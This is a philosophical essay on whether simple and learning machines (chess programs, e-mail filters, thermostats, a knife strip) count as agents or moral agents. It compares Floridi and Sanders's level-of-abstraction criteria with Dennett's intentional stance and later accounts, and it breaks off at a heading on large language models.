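A chess program on a phone might look several moves ahead, score the positions it could reach and play the move with the best score. After each game, it would adjust the stored numbers it uses for scoring, unless its owner had switched learning off. We can grant that it is interactive and autonomous, as Floridi does for Menace.

A chess program with learning turned off never changes how it chooses moves, so Floridi and Sanders don't count it as adaptable, or as an agent, even over 1,000 games. Dennett still counts it as an intentional system, because an opponent who attacks its queen can expect it to save the queen unless it has a better move.

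With learning turned on, the program is like Menace. Floridi and Sanders would count it as an agent only if the observer follows many games without seeing the code or the stored numbers. Dennett's verdict is the same in all these cases, though he might revise the beliefs he ascribes. If the program starts to give up pawns for an attack, he could say that it now believes pawns are worth less.

The verdicts reverse if a bug scrambles the stored numbers after every game. Playing still changes how the program chooses its moves, so for Floridi and Sanders it can be an agent when its code is hidden. But supposing that it wants to win is no longer useful, so for Dennett it is no longer an intentional system.

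Under either account, the program is not a moral agent while it only plays harmless games. If its owner staked someone else's savings on the result, the learning version could do serious harm, and it would be a moral agent under Floridi and Sanders's criterion at the level of abstraction where it is an agent. Dennett would still not blame it, because it has no beliefs about its own beliefs or about savings.

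### Measuring agency

Researchers later turned Dennett's idea into something a computer can calculate. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing a system. A device description specifies how the system responds to each input, while an agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. Let M_d be the probability that the device descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and M_g the probability that the agent descriptions give to it. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

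P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device can respond only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, but this still allows about 10¹⁴ devices. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did, so the probability that it was an agent was about 99.9 percent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, it counted as a device.

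Two results show how much depends on the descriptions available. The method gave a triangle that moved at random a 92 percent probability of being a device, but it allows only two possibilities, device or agent. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device descriptions explained this path better than descriptions of agents with a single fixed goal did. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to change its goal, the agent descriptions explained the same path much better than the device descriptions.

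Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's prior knowledge and limited computing power. They also agree with Dennett that an observer can have reason to take the intentional stance toward a system that never learns. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves in Go, can be purely reactive, yet "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of it than the huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers that make up its mechanism. A purely reactive network with fixed numbers would fail Floridi and Sanders's conditions for both autonomy and adaptability.

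*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) instead defines agents causally, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. To test the chess program, one could change the rules so that the checkmated player wins. With learning on, the program might gradually start exposing its king, but with learning off it would keep trying to win the old way.

This is closer to Floridi and Sanders because it makes adaptation essential, but unlike in their account, reading the code does not change the result of the experiment. The observer still has to decide which variables to include. Including the programmers may change the answer for the fixed program, because they would have written it differently under the new rules. MacDermott and colleagues then returned to prediction in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which scores a system by how much better assuming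 a goal predicts its behaviour than random guessing does.

### Do the conditions belong to systems or to descriptions?

In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca contrasts Floridi and Sanders with Dennett more sharply. On this reading, Floridi and Sanders treat interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as internal properties. A machine that has them would be an agent whether or not anyone can interpret it as one, and its agency would not depend on how it is described.

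Floridi's own statements rule this out. He says there is no absolute way to identify an agent without a level of abstraction. In his paper on the Turing test, he adds that each of the three properties makes sense only at a prescribed level. His example is a swinging pendulum, which is autonomous if the observer leaves out gravity and air resistance. He says it becomes adaptive when the description includes air resistance, and interactive when it also includes the whistling sound the pendulum makes. It is hard to see why slowing down in air should count as a change of rule, but the example clearly shows that he thinks the pendulum can gain or lose these properties when only the description changes.

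Figà-Talamanca's main example also fits the definitions badly. A self-driving car learns of an obstacle and changes its route without telling the driver. The example is meant to show adaptability, but a car that always followed the same route-finding rule would also change its route.

The reading is right, though, that once the observer has chosen a level, she can't make a system adaptable by finding it helpful to think of it that way. Being adaptable is like being visible from a road. Whether a house is visible from a given road is a fact, but it depends on both the house and the road, so anyone who asks whether the house is visible must say from where.

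One could try to make agency an internal property again by calling something an agent if it meets the conditions at *some* level, since whether such a level exists does not depend on which one the observer uses. Floridi comes close to this idea when he says that most things are not agents at any level. Under this definition, the chess program with learning on would be an agent even while an engineer was reading its code, because a level that hides the code would still exist. But Floridi would have to give up his claim that agency disappears when the code is in view, and an investigator still would not know which level to use when the program does harm.

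## Is the choice of level arbitrary?

Suppose Tom wrote an e-mail filter that learns from its user's corrections, and Priya uses it. She sees which messages arrive and which get through, so the filter can be an agent at her level of abstraction. Tom also sees the code and the stored records, so it is not an agent at his. If the filter blocks an e-mail from Priya's hospital, Priya would say that a moral agent has done harm and Tom would say that software has malfunctioned, but neither would be mistaken about any fact.

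In this theory, a system S is an agent only relative to a level of abstraction L, written Agent(S, L). But a person who asks whether the filter is accountable for the lost letter names only S, and nothing in the filter determines L. According to the abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, the level depends on how one "chooses to describe" the system. If one choice is as good as another, then whether the filter is a moral agent is arbitrary.

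The moral half of the definition seems to have the same problem. Floridi calls the futuristic hospital thermostat morally charged because its level of abstraction includes the patients' well-being. An observer who recorded only the temperature and the electricity bill would find nothing moral about it, even though its effect on the patients would be the same. Luthra (2018), in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, reasons this way about AlphaGo, which may have disheartened the champion it beat. Luthra counts AlphaGo as an agent but not a moral agent, because the level at which it is an agent has no observable for the opponent's feelings. Adding that observable would make AlphaGo a moral agent without changing the program.

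Floridi can avoid this part of the problem because his criterion requires only that an agent be able to cause good or evil, which a program can do whether or not anyone records it. This reading is better, since otherwise a company could make its software morally neutral by not measuring the harm. But it doesn't help with the other half of the definition, because whether a program is adaptable does depend on the level of abstraction.

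### Hiding code and reading minds

Floridi thinks the appropriate level for software depends on whether users can see the code. Users of early programs could read the code and inspect the whole state, so a level that included everything was appropriate. He calls this the "open source" view. Sellers now usually keep users from seeing the code, and he considers a level that hides it appropriate for such software. He calls this the commercial view, and a learning program is an agent only under this view.

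Suppose Tom's company lets users read the filter's code and records, then hides both in the next version and changes nothing else. By Floridi's standard, hiding them turns the filter into a moral agent. If a court ordered the company to disclose them, the filter would become a mere program again, possibly during a trial about the harm it did.

Floridi could answer that a level is a choice of observables and has nothing to do with access. Priya could always have ignored the published code, and the filter would have been an agent at that level too. This stops secrecy from creating agents. But it also removes his reason for thinking that the concealed level is the appropriate one for commercial software, so he would have to find another. (Neural networks complicate matters further, since people can see their weights without understanding them.)

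The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose a scanner records the complete state of Alice's brain and body, and scientists know the rule that leads from each state and input to the next. When Alice burns her hand and learns to avoid the stove, they see her state change while the rule stays the same. Like Menace with its boxes open, she is not adaptable at this level, so she is not an agent, let alone a moral one. Floridi makes accountability a necessary condition of responsibility, so she cannot be responsible for anything either, which means that a murderer could escape blame by volunteering for a scan.

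This problem arises even if nobody builds the scanner, because observables need not be measurable. If a complete description of Alice is possible even in principle, as followers of Hobbes believe, there is already a level at which she is not an agent.

Floridi reasonably replies that the right level for studying moral agents must count human beings as agents, since they are the standard case, so a level at which Alice doesn't count as an agent is the wrong one. But if seeing everything about Alice does not show that she isn't an agent, then by the same reasoning, seeing everything about the filter does not show that it isn't one. Floridi would then have to withdraw his verdict on Menace at the lowest level.

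The requirement is also too weak to single out LoA₂, the level in the hospital story. A level that adds an observable for understanding moral reasons still counts human adults as agents but excludes the filter.

### Users and designers

One way to remove the arbitrariness is to give the more detailed view priority. In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) compare a user's view, which they call LoA1, with a designer's view, which they call LoA2. Floridi and Sanders use similar labels for different levels. Their LoA₁ is the very abstract level where Alice resembles an earthquake, and their LoA₂ hides the inner workings of H and W, so it is closer to the user's view than to the designer's.

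Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf think of an artificial agent as something that a table controls. Such a table lists what the program does in each state for each input, and it can be of three kinds. For an e-mail filter, they might look like this:

- **Unmodifiable:** The table stays as the designer wrote it. The filter can never revise its own rules.
- **Modifiable:** The filter can change part of the table, such as the entries for particular senders, when its user corrects it.
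- **Fully modifiable:** The filter can change the whole table, including the entries that control how it learns.

A user may be unable to tell an agent with an unmodifiable table from a human being, but the designer, who can see the table, can. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent, and that its designer has full responsibility for what it does. They then consider an agent with a fully modifiable table that meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions. It is capable of "learning*" and "intentionality*", where the asterisks distinguish the machine's abilities from the human ones. They argue that the designer of this agent still has strong moral responsibility. The change from "full" to "strong" seems to allow that the designer's share may shrink.

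Floridi and Sanders could accept Grodzinsky and colleagues' first conclusion at the designer's level, where a program that cannot change its rules is not adaptable. The two sides disagree about whether that level should take precedence over the user's. Its greater detail is not enough to justify this, because a detailed enough level also reveals people's blood groups, which have no bearing on moral agency. Grodzinsky and colleagues also need to claim that a fixed table matters morally, and the obvious reason it would is that everything in it comes from the designer.

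Taking the designer's view still leaves a choice of level, because there is more than one designer. The engineer who designed the processor in Priya's laptop knows that it follows the same fixed set of instructions whatever program it runs. To her, those instructions are the table, which never changes, and the filter's code and records are both contents of memory. Tom counts the code as the table, so for him the table changes whenever the filter rewrites its code.

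*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* supports Grodzinsky and colleagues with a test that does not mention levels. The test traces a system's rules back to their source, then traces that source's rules back to their own source, and so on. If every such chain reaches a human being outside the system after finitely many steps, the system is not a moral agent and that human being is responsible. A mousetrap fails at the first step because people supplied its rules. A learning filter fails one step later because its rules come from a learning routine that stays as a programmer wrote it. According to the paper, self-modifying code and programs that evolve by selection follow the same pattern.

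A fully modifiable table might pass. If the filter can rewrite the learning routine that writes its own rules, the sequence loops and need never reach Tom. The paper claims only that this lies beyond foreseeable technology, not that it is impossible. For such a table, Tom's responsibility has to rest on something else. He chose to build and release a program whose later behaviour he could not predict, and he could have tested it, limited it or kept it to himself. That remains true however far the filter departs from what he wanted, although how much blame he deserves depends on how careful he was.

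The paper also gives a good argument against letting responsibility depend on what people know about a machine's construction. Some people think that if machines build other machines over many generations, the person who started the process gradually ceases to be responsible for the result. Suppose someone switches on what looks like a single machine, and it produces a mousetrap. She seems fully responsible for it. On this view, if she later learned that thousands of generations of machines had been built inside the casing, she could disclaim some of that responsibility, although she had done nothing different. The paper calls this unsatisfactory, and it is just as unsatisfactory if the filter stops being a moral agent when someone opens a file.

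Tracing rules to their source still involves some choices of description. The paper exempts a sane adult by counting her as one of the sources of her own rules, despite everything she got from her parents and teachers. A learning program also contributes to its current rules, so someone has to decide how much contribution is enough for the exemption.

### Who chooses, and why

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, take the argument in a more political direction. As Luthra explains, they hold that a new technology has "interpretive flexibility", meaning that people have not yet agreed what it is or what it is for. Designers, consumers and other interest groups eventually settle on a meaning. Johnson and Miller think the meaning of "artificial agent" is still unsettled. They would therefore stop asking whether computers really are moral agents and ask what people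 should make of them. They recommend avoiding the term and thinking of computers as tethered to the people who design and use them.

Luthra illustrates the idea with electronic synthesizers. In the 1960s Bob Moog and Don Buchla independently built instruments from similar electronics. Moog's had a keyboard, while Buchla wanted to escape the conventional scale and used devices such as pressure-sensitive pads. Nothing in the circuits determined which instrument was the real synthesizer, but consumers and standards favoured Moog's.

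Floridi's own remarks about software support Johnson and Miller's point. He describes the level at which the filter is an agent as the commercial view, and the seller decides whether the user can see more. Secrecy already protects the company's code from competitors. If it also makes the filter the accountable source of the harm, the company benefits again. Priya would prefer a description that includes the company.

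A description can be correct even if the person giving it benefits from it. Priya has an interest too, since she may want compensation, and Tom may be blameless. Luthra's other example is the bicycle. Manufacturers gave up the high-wheeled Victorian design partly because it was dangerous and partly because people thought it improper for women to ride. Both were social pressures, but only the danger was a good reason to change the design. The same may be true of levels of abstraction, so we should ask whether there are good reasons for choosing one over another.

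Luthra accepts that technology is tied to people but disagrees about the vocabulary, arguing that treating machines as agents helps people recognise how much human responsibility developing them requires. It could have that effect on a conscientious designer, but a less conscientious one could still use the word "agent" as an excuse.

### Pluralism without relativism

Floridi and Sanders anticipated the charge that their method makes everything relative. In a passage that Luthra quotes from their 2004 paper, they write that stating the level "allows pluralism without endorsing relativism". One system can have many correct descriptions, but it does not follow that every description is acceptable, because people can compare and assess levels. Floridi says they can rank collections of levels by how informative, coherent, elegant and explanatory they are, and by how well they fit the data. He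 adds that people can compare two analyses fairly if both use the same level.

Wine is the standard example. Floridi and Sanders describe three levels, for tasting it, buying it and keeping it in a cellar. The tasting level has observables such as sweetness and acidity, the buying level has the supplier and the price, and the cellaring level has the serving temperature and the number of bottles left. The tasting level is irrelevant to someone placing an order. People can also combine levels. Floridi suggests that someone running a cellar might use the cellaring level together with a yearly tasting.

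This rebuts the crudest form of relativism, since the buyer's level is clearly better for buying. But the wine levels never lead to opposite answers to the same question, whereas Priya's and Tom's do when someone asks whether the filter is an agent. Theirs are different levels, so Floridi's second rule cannot be used to choose between them. His first rule gives a mixed result because Tom's level is more informative and explains more, while Priya's is simpler. Choosing between them therefore requires saying what the description is for.

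Suppose the filter blocked the hospital's letter because the letter mentioned the same drugs as several pharmacy advertisements Priya had marked as junk. If the purpose is to repair the filter, Priya's level is enough for a first attempt, since she can mark the letter as wanted. If the filter keeps blocking medical mail, someone has to find the stored records that link drug names to junk. That requires Tom's level, at which the filter is not an agent.

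Neither level is suitable for assigning blame, because neither has an observable for what anyone knew or meant. Investigators would want to know whether users had complained about lost medical mail, whether Tom had tested for it and whether his employer had rushed him. They could in principle record all this and still leave out the code, so that the filter remained an agent alongside the people. But they would probably read the code to judge whether Tom could have foreseen the fault, and the filter would then no longer count as an agent.

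Floridi's case is stronger when the purpose is prediction. If Priya wants to know whether next week's letter will get through, she can go by what the filter has done lately. Tom could find out more reliably by testing a similar letter on a copy of the filter with her records in it, but that takes time and access she doesn't have. For a quick guess, her level is the better choice, and at that level the filter is an agent. But prediction is the purpose least connected to morality. Priya could predict a filter with fixed rules in much the same way, and the convenience of her method is no reason to hold either filter accountable.

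Floridi could name a purpose, such as identifying every source of good and evil, human or not. LoA₂ may suit that purpose, but people who think that a moral agent needs a mind will not accept that the concept of a moral agent has that purpose. Besides, Tom can identify the filter as the source of the lost letter at his own level, where the filter is not an agent.

### Frames in reinforcement learning

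Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that builds systems to learn from rewards, have reached a similar view of agency by another route. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame. They understand agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they adopt four conditions for it from earlier work. Each condition, they argue, requires a choice that the system itself does not make for the observer:

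- **The system has a boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a program that learns with a neural network, one can draw the boundary around the whole network or around its last few layers, and the best policy for the agent may differ accordingly.
- **It is the source of its own actions.** A bird flapping its wings is, and a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball is not. But a causal model may contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.
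- **It has a goal.** One can always describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- **It adapts.** A policy that assigns one fixed action to each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of policy counts.

The argument about goals can also be made mathematically. A researcher cannot tell from a system's behaviour alone which rewards it is pursuing. A reward of zero for every outcome always fits, because then no action is better than any other and whatever the system does is optimal. To infer the goal, the researcher has to add an assumption, such as a preference for simpler explanations.

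The condition about adapting explains why Menace is a problem case. Floridi used "transition rule" in two senses, and Abel and colleagues would require him to say which changes count as adaptation before giving a verdict. Their frame also includes the boundary between a system and its environment. The definition of a level omits this boundary, but an annotation like van Leeuwen's could record it. For Priya's filter, someone would have to specify whether her corrections come from outside the system and whether a new record counts as a new rule.

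Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Their examples show that the choices affect the verdict and that the system does not determine them, but not that every choice is equally good. The paper contains no formal proof and leaves open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that frames could be judged by their predictive or explanatory power, as in Dennett's intentional stance. If that test works, the choice is not arbitrary.

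### Relative speed

Speed is relative but not arbitrary. A passenger on a train can be at rest relative to her seat while moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one measurement into the other, and the choice of frame doesn't affect what happens. If the train hits another one, the damage is the same whether an investigator measures speeds relative to the track or to a seat.

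A description at one level of abstraction can be converted into a description at a less detailed level, but not the reverse. Tom can work out from the code and the records that the filter will seem to change its rules when Priya uses it. He can therefore agree that it is an agent relative to her level, so their verdicts do not conflict. The only reason Priya cannot work out Tom's description from hers is that she has less information.

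Whatever level anyone chooses, the filter blocked the letter, Priya missed it, and Tom either tested his program or did not. If what people ought to do still depends on whether the filter is a moral agent once all these facts are known, then their duties could change just because someone decided to include the code in the description. If it doesn't, the relativity is harmless, but we could also stop calling the filter a moral agent without changing what anyone ought to do. So even though relativity to a level doesn't make agency arbitrary, it makes agency a poor basis for deciding who owes what to whom.

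Institutions could remove some of the freedom to choose a level by fixing it in advance. Turing did this for his test, and speed limits do it too, because everyone understands them as limits on speed relative to the road. A regulator might require inspectors to assess all learning filters by a month of incoming and outgoing messages, without looking at the code. Tom's company could not then switch to a description that suited it better after an accident, which would address part of Johnson and Miller's concern. But the regulator would still need a reason to leave out the code, and protecting a company's trade secrets would not justify calling its filter a moral agent.

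## Do thermostats and other simple devices count as agents?

The freedom to choose a level of abstraction also affects how many things count as agents. An e-mail filter at least learns, but if a worn-out thermostat also meets the three conditions for agency at some level, calling something an agent tells us very little. The thermostat would also be a moral agent, since on Floridi's criterion any agent that can do good or harm is a moral agent, and a cold room can harm people.

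### A recipe for making agents

There is a general way to make a simple device look like an agent. Suppose that a fixed rule F determines the device's next state s′:

s′ = F(s, h, u, v)

Here s is the part of the present state that the observer records and h is the part she leaves out. Similarly, u stands for the inputs she records and v for those she leaves out. Her description can go wrong in two ways:

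- **She leaves out v.** The device sometimes changes although no recorded input has changed, so it looks autonomous.
- **She leaves out h.** If earlier interactions altered h, the device now responds differently to the same s and u. Its rule seems to have changed, so it looks adaptable.

The device remains interactive as long as she records at least one input and one output.

An ordinary thermostat is enough for this. Imagine one that heats a cellar whose surroundings stay at 10°C all year. Its dial is set to 20°C, and it turns the heater on when its sensor reads slightly below that and off when it reads slightly above. At first, the heater runs for 30 minutes an hour. But warmth gradually damages the sensor, which after some years reads 2 degrees too high, so the thermostat now keeps the cellar at 18°C. A room loses heat roughly in proportion to how much warmer it is than its surroundings.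 That difference has fallen from 10 degrees to 8, so the heater now runs for only 24 minutes an hour.

Suppose an observer records only the dial and the heater. Turning the dial up makes the heater run more, and the heater warms the cellar, so the thermostat is interactive. The heater goes on and off all day while nobody touches the dial, so the thermostat is autonomous. The same setting used to produce 30 minutes of heating and now produces 24, so the thermostat is adaptable. The observer could check that use rather than age caused this change by comparing the thermostat with an identical one that had stayed in its box. The worn thermostat is therefore an agent at this level of abstraction.

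If she adds the cellar's temperature and the sensor's error to her level of abstraction, the thermostat no longer counts as an agent. It follows the same rule it always has, turning the heater on when the temperature plus the error falls below the dial setting. Menace also stops counting as an agent when its boxes are open, although its play had changed through learning, while the thermostat's behavior changed only through wear.

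### The hospital thermostat

Floridi uses half of this recipe himself. His verdict on the hospital thermostat depends on what the observer records:

| What the observer records | Verdict |
|---|---|
| patients' data, room temperature, the device's state and its control of the heater | interactive, but neither autonomous nor adaptable |
| only the device's colour, which changes in response to its surroundings | autonomous, but not interactive |
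| the colour and the changes in the surroundings | interactive, but not autonomous |

Only the futuristic version, which is autonomous and regulates its own criteria, counts as an agent.

The device responds to its surroundings, but when the observer records only the colour, Floridi calls it autonomous because she has not recorded those surroundings. This fits the abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, where autonomy is relative to a level of abstraction. He therefore can't reject the first half of the recipe as a misuse of his method.

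Floridi classifies a thermostat as adaptable in his video-camera table, but the table uses a different level of abstraction, so it does not strictly contradict these verdicts. He may have meant only that a thermostat adjusts the heating to the temperature, which it does by following a fixed rule.

The moral half of the theory makes the problem worse. Suppose the worn thermostat controls a ward with three patients, each with a desired comfort score of 8 out of 10. The threshold function is again the distance between actual and desired well-being. While the sensor is accurate, the patients score 7, 8 and 7, so the distance is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. After the ward has cooled by 2 degrees, they score 6, 5 and 2, and the distance is √(2² + 3² + 6²) = 7.

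If the hospital's tolerance is 5, the thermostat now counts as an evil agent, even though the only problem is a sensor that someone needs to replace. It still counts as an agent because adding the comfort scores to the observer's level of abstraction does not show her the sensor's error or the exact temperature.

Dennett also discusses a thermostat in *True Believers*, for nearly the opposite purpose. A simple thermostat has so few connections to the world that its states are hardly about temperature, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. If an engineer gives it more ways to detect and produce warmth, it suits fewer other jobs, and it makes more sense to say that it has beliefs about the room. Dennett sees no exact point at which belief begins. The cellar thermostat, by contrast, becomes an agent when someone removes things from its description rather than when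 someone improves the machine.

### The knife strip

Floridi anticipates the worry about trivial agents. He replies that most entities are not agents at any level of abstraction, since otherwise we would have to consider whether the magnetic strip that holds a knife to the kitchen wall is morally accountable. He calls that absurd but does not show that the strip fails his conditions for agency.

The recipe also works on the magnetic knife strip. Suppose an observer records only which knife someone puts on the strip and whether the strip is holding it. The strip and the knife pull on each other, and Floridi himself gives the gravitational force between bodies as an example of interactivity. When vibration from a passing lorry shakes a knife loose, to her the strip seems to let go by itself, because she doesn't record vibrations. Years of knocks also weaken the magnet until the strip drops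 a cleaver it used to hold. She doesn't record the magnet's strength, so the strip's rule seems to have changed through use. The strip is therefore an agent at this level of abstraction, and a moral agent if the falling cleaver can hurt someone.

Something can escape the recipe if its past doesn't affect how it responds, or if nothing the observer leaves out can disturb it. Few household objects meet either condition, so Floridi's claim about most entities is doubtful unless he restricts the choice of levels. If he replied that the observer's level is poor for any sensible purpose, he would have to explain why hiding a magnet's strength is worse than hiding a filter's code.

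His better reply is that an adaptable system can be viewed as "learning its own mode of operation", and a magnet that grows weaker is not learning anything. Figà-Talamanca paraphrases the condition in this stronger sense, as the ability to learn from earlier interactions and adjust behaviour "to optimize it". This would exclude the strip and the worn thermostat. But to distinguish learning from wear, we need a standard by which the later behaviour is better, and the three conditions do not provide one.

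### An octopus's arm

Even something that really learns may be only part of an agent. Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's arm meets all three conditions. The arms contain about three fifths of the animal's nervous system. An arm responds to what its suckers touch and taste, so it is interactive. It can move without instructions from the brain and keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being cut off, so it is autonomous. It also seems to store movement patterns learned through experience, so it is adaptable.

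When an octopus fetches food, nerves in the arm determine where the arm bends to bring the food to the mouth. Figà-Talamanca imagines a severed arm making the same movement. Without the rest of the animal, nobody could tell whether the arm was fetching the food, inspecting it or merely twitching. He concludes that the arm is not an agent because it lacks "functional unity", which requires a system both to generate its own goals and to pursue them. The arm can pursue a goal but does not generate it, and even the brain lacks functional unity by itself. He says the same of AI systems, such as a car's software, which drives only because a person has decided to go somewhere.

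One could answer that the octopus's arm may not be adaptable. Figà-Talamanca says only that the arm's movement patterns most likely come from experience, and the octopus stores what it learns about objects in its brain. If the arm carries out fixed patterns flexibly, it meets only two of the conditions.

Floridi could also accept that the arm is an agent at a level that leaves out the rest of the octopus. He already counts a company as an agent, although the people in it are agents too. Figà-Talamanca considers a similar reply about sailors, whose tasks make full sense only as part of sailing the ship. He answers that we can still recognise a sailor's steering or calculating as intentional when we watch that sailor alone, but we cannot do this with a compass.

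He also mentions a possible exception, a 2013 artwork by Tino Sehgal at the Venice Biennale. Performers mingled with the visitors, then flailed on the ground and announced the work's title. A visitor who didn't know about the artwork might not have understood any one performer's behaviour, but the performers were obviously agents. So being unable to interpret an arm by itself does not prove that the arm isn't an agent. The important difference is that the performers have their own goals, so this argument is about goals rather than interpretation.

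### Norms that come from within

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, had already proposed a definition that requires such goals. They call the result minimal agency, and it has three conditions:

- **Individuality:** The system itself creates the boundary between it and its environment, as a cell does when it builds its membrane.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** The system adjusts how it interacts with its environment in a way that the environment usually does not. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it, but steers with small movements of its wings.
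- **Normativity:** The system regulates the interaction according to a norm that comes from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

They give examples of systems that fall short. A gas in a container fails all three conditions, because only the container holds it together. A kitten whose mother warms it is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is the one acting. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremors, but they do not follow any norm of hers. A bacterium that swims towards food, however, meets all three conditions, because it must feed to stay alive.

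The cellar thermostat does not meet this definition of an agent. People decide whether the heater counts as part of it, the number on the dial is their norm, and the thermostat comes to no harm if the cellar gets cold. The knife strip fails for similar reasons, and the octopus's arm probably fails too, because it depends on the rest of the animal to survive. Leaving details out of the description does not make any of them agents, since the definition concerns how a system maintains itself, regardless of what an observer records.

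Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that an agent's identity cannot depend on an observer. The observer is an agent, so her identity would depend on another observer, and so on without end. Floridi could reply that a person can draw a boundary around a thermostat even if no one has drawn one around her.

Some gas heaters are a difficult case for their definition too. A pilot flame warms a device that generates an electric current, which holds open the valve that feeds the flame. The flame, current and valve keep one another going, much as the definition requires of an autonomous system. But the heater does not adjust how it interacts with its surroundings to protect the flame. An engineer could add a shutter that closed whenever a draught made the flame flicker. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably still deny that the heater was an agent, because they think that regulation must come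 from the system as a whole rather than from a single controlling component. They admit that this requirement is hard to specify.

Floridi would have to give up most of his theory to accept their definition, because it excludes the e-mail filter, the machine in the hospital story and nearly all other software along with the thermostat. The definition does not require life and allows for self-sustaining networks of social habits, so some organisations might qualify. But Floridi wanted to explain the harm that software can do, and a filter can lose an important letter even though it has nothing at stake.

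### Agency as a profile

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency by degrees, along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, the pursuit of some states and avoidance of others
- autonomy, the ability to start acting without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, to learn
- efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help
- planning, the ability to pursue goals over a long time
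- intentionality, the ability to act for reasons

A system must be somewhat goal-directed to be an agent. It must aim for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintain them when something disturbs it. Dung follows Dennett in testing for this by asking whether ascribing goals to the system helps to predict, understand or control it. A table fails this test. So does a pocket calculator, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. A robot that chose all its movements at random would also fail, however active it was. The knife strip should fail too, since saying that it wants to hold knives doesn't help predict when it will drop one.

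A thermostat is a borderline case. It keeps the room near one temperature even when someone opens a window or lights a stove. But once we know when it switches on, saying that it wants the room to be warm adds little. If it does count as an agent, it also has some autonomy and efficacy, because it turns on the heater without waiting for a person. It cannot plan or act for reasons.

Counting a thermostat as an agent is not much of a problem on this account, because it doesn't imply that a thermostat has as much agency as a nurse. In Dung's scheme, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A nurse clearly has more agency than a thermostat by this definition.

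The account also preserves much of what Floridi wanted, since it allows machines to be agents and none of its dimensions requires consciousness by definition. But his argument requires that each thing either is or isn't an agent, because it counts any agent that can do harm as a moral agent. If agency is a profile across several dimensions, someone would have to decide how much is enough, and on which dimensions. Dung doesn't try to answer this, and sets moral agency aside as a more specific capacity to act for moral reasons.

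Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, treats agency as a matter of degree but sets a minimum standard. An agent must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of its environment. This excludes the ordinary thermostat, which only reacts. An agent does not have to learn, since Bent counts a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent although it cannot improve with experience. The boundary is still not very clear. A smart home that maintains temperature settings and remembers recent preferences sounds much like a thermostat with a memory, yet Bent uses it as the example of the lowest grade of consistency over time.

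### Adding a fourth condition

A smaller repair is to keep Floridi and Sanders's three conditions and add a fourth. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Wissuchek and Zschech add normativity, which they take from Barandiaran and colleagues but understand less strictly, as behaviour guided by goals that people may supply. Their typology of AI systems has eight dimensions, each starting at a "non-agentic" level. For example, they consider an analytical tool non-agentic if it works only when a person starts it and that person keeps complete control over the outcome.

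The new condition excludes natural objects, such as a rock that responds differently to the weather as it erodes, because they have no goals. The thermostat still meets the condition, since its goal is to maintain the temperature set on its dial. Even the knife strip might meet it if its maker's purpose counts as its goal.

Requiring a goal would exclude more systems if the requirement were part of adaptability instead of a separate condition. A change in a system's rule would then count only if it came from a process that tends to make the system better at reaching its goal. The worn thermostat would fail because its damaged sensor makes it worse at keeping the temperature set on the dial, and the knife strip would fail because knocks make it worse at holding knives. A thermostat that learned how long the cellar takes to warm up, and started heating earlier, would pass this part of the test.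 Floridi would presumably accept that, since he is willing to count a futuristic thermostat as an agent.

Without the words "tends to", every change would have to be an improvement, and a filter that learned the wrong rule from its user's corrections would not count as adapting once it started to lose important letters.

This repair solves only half of the problem. The learning thermostat may still respond only to the temperature and the time of day, and an observer who chooses a level of abstraction that omits both will still find it autonomous. Floridi would also have to rule out levels that omit an input merely to make a device look autonomous.

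Requiring agents to have a goal would also exclude groups with no goal of their own, which Floridi wanted to include. A company that aims to make a profit could still be an agent, but the drivers in a traffic jam could not collectively be one. Floridi may be able to accept this, because his 2016 proposal about distributed responsibility applies to the individual agents in a network and does not require the network itself to be an agent.

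## Large language models as agents without intelligence

Floridi and Sanders took their early examples of artificial agents from simple technology, such as e-mail filters. Floridi later found a far more impressive example in large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, he argued in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) that these programs act successfully without being intelligent at all.

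A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it calculates the probability of every possible next token from the text so far and billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first to predict vast amounts of existing text and then, through reinforcement learning, to give replies that people prefer. The weights normally stay the same while people use the model.

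### From the 2004 paper to "artificial agency"

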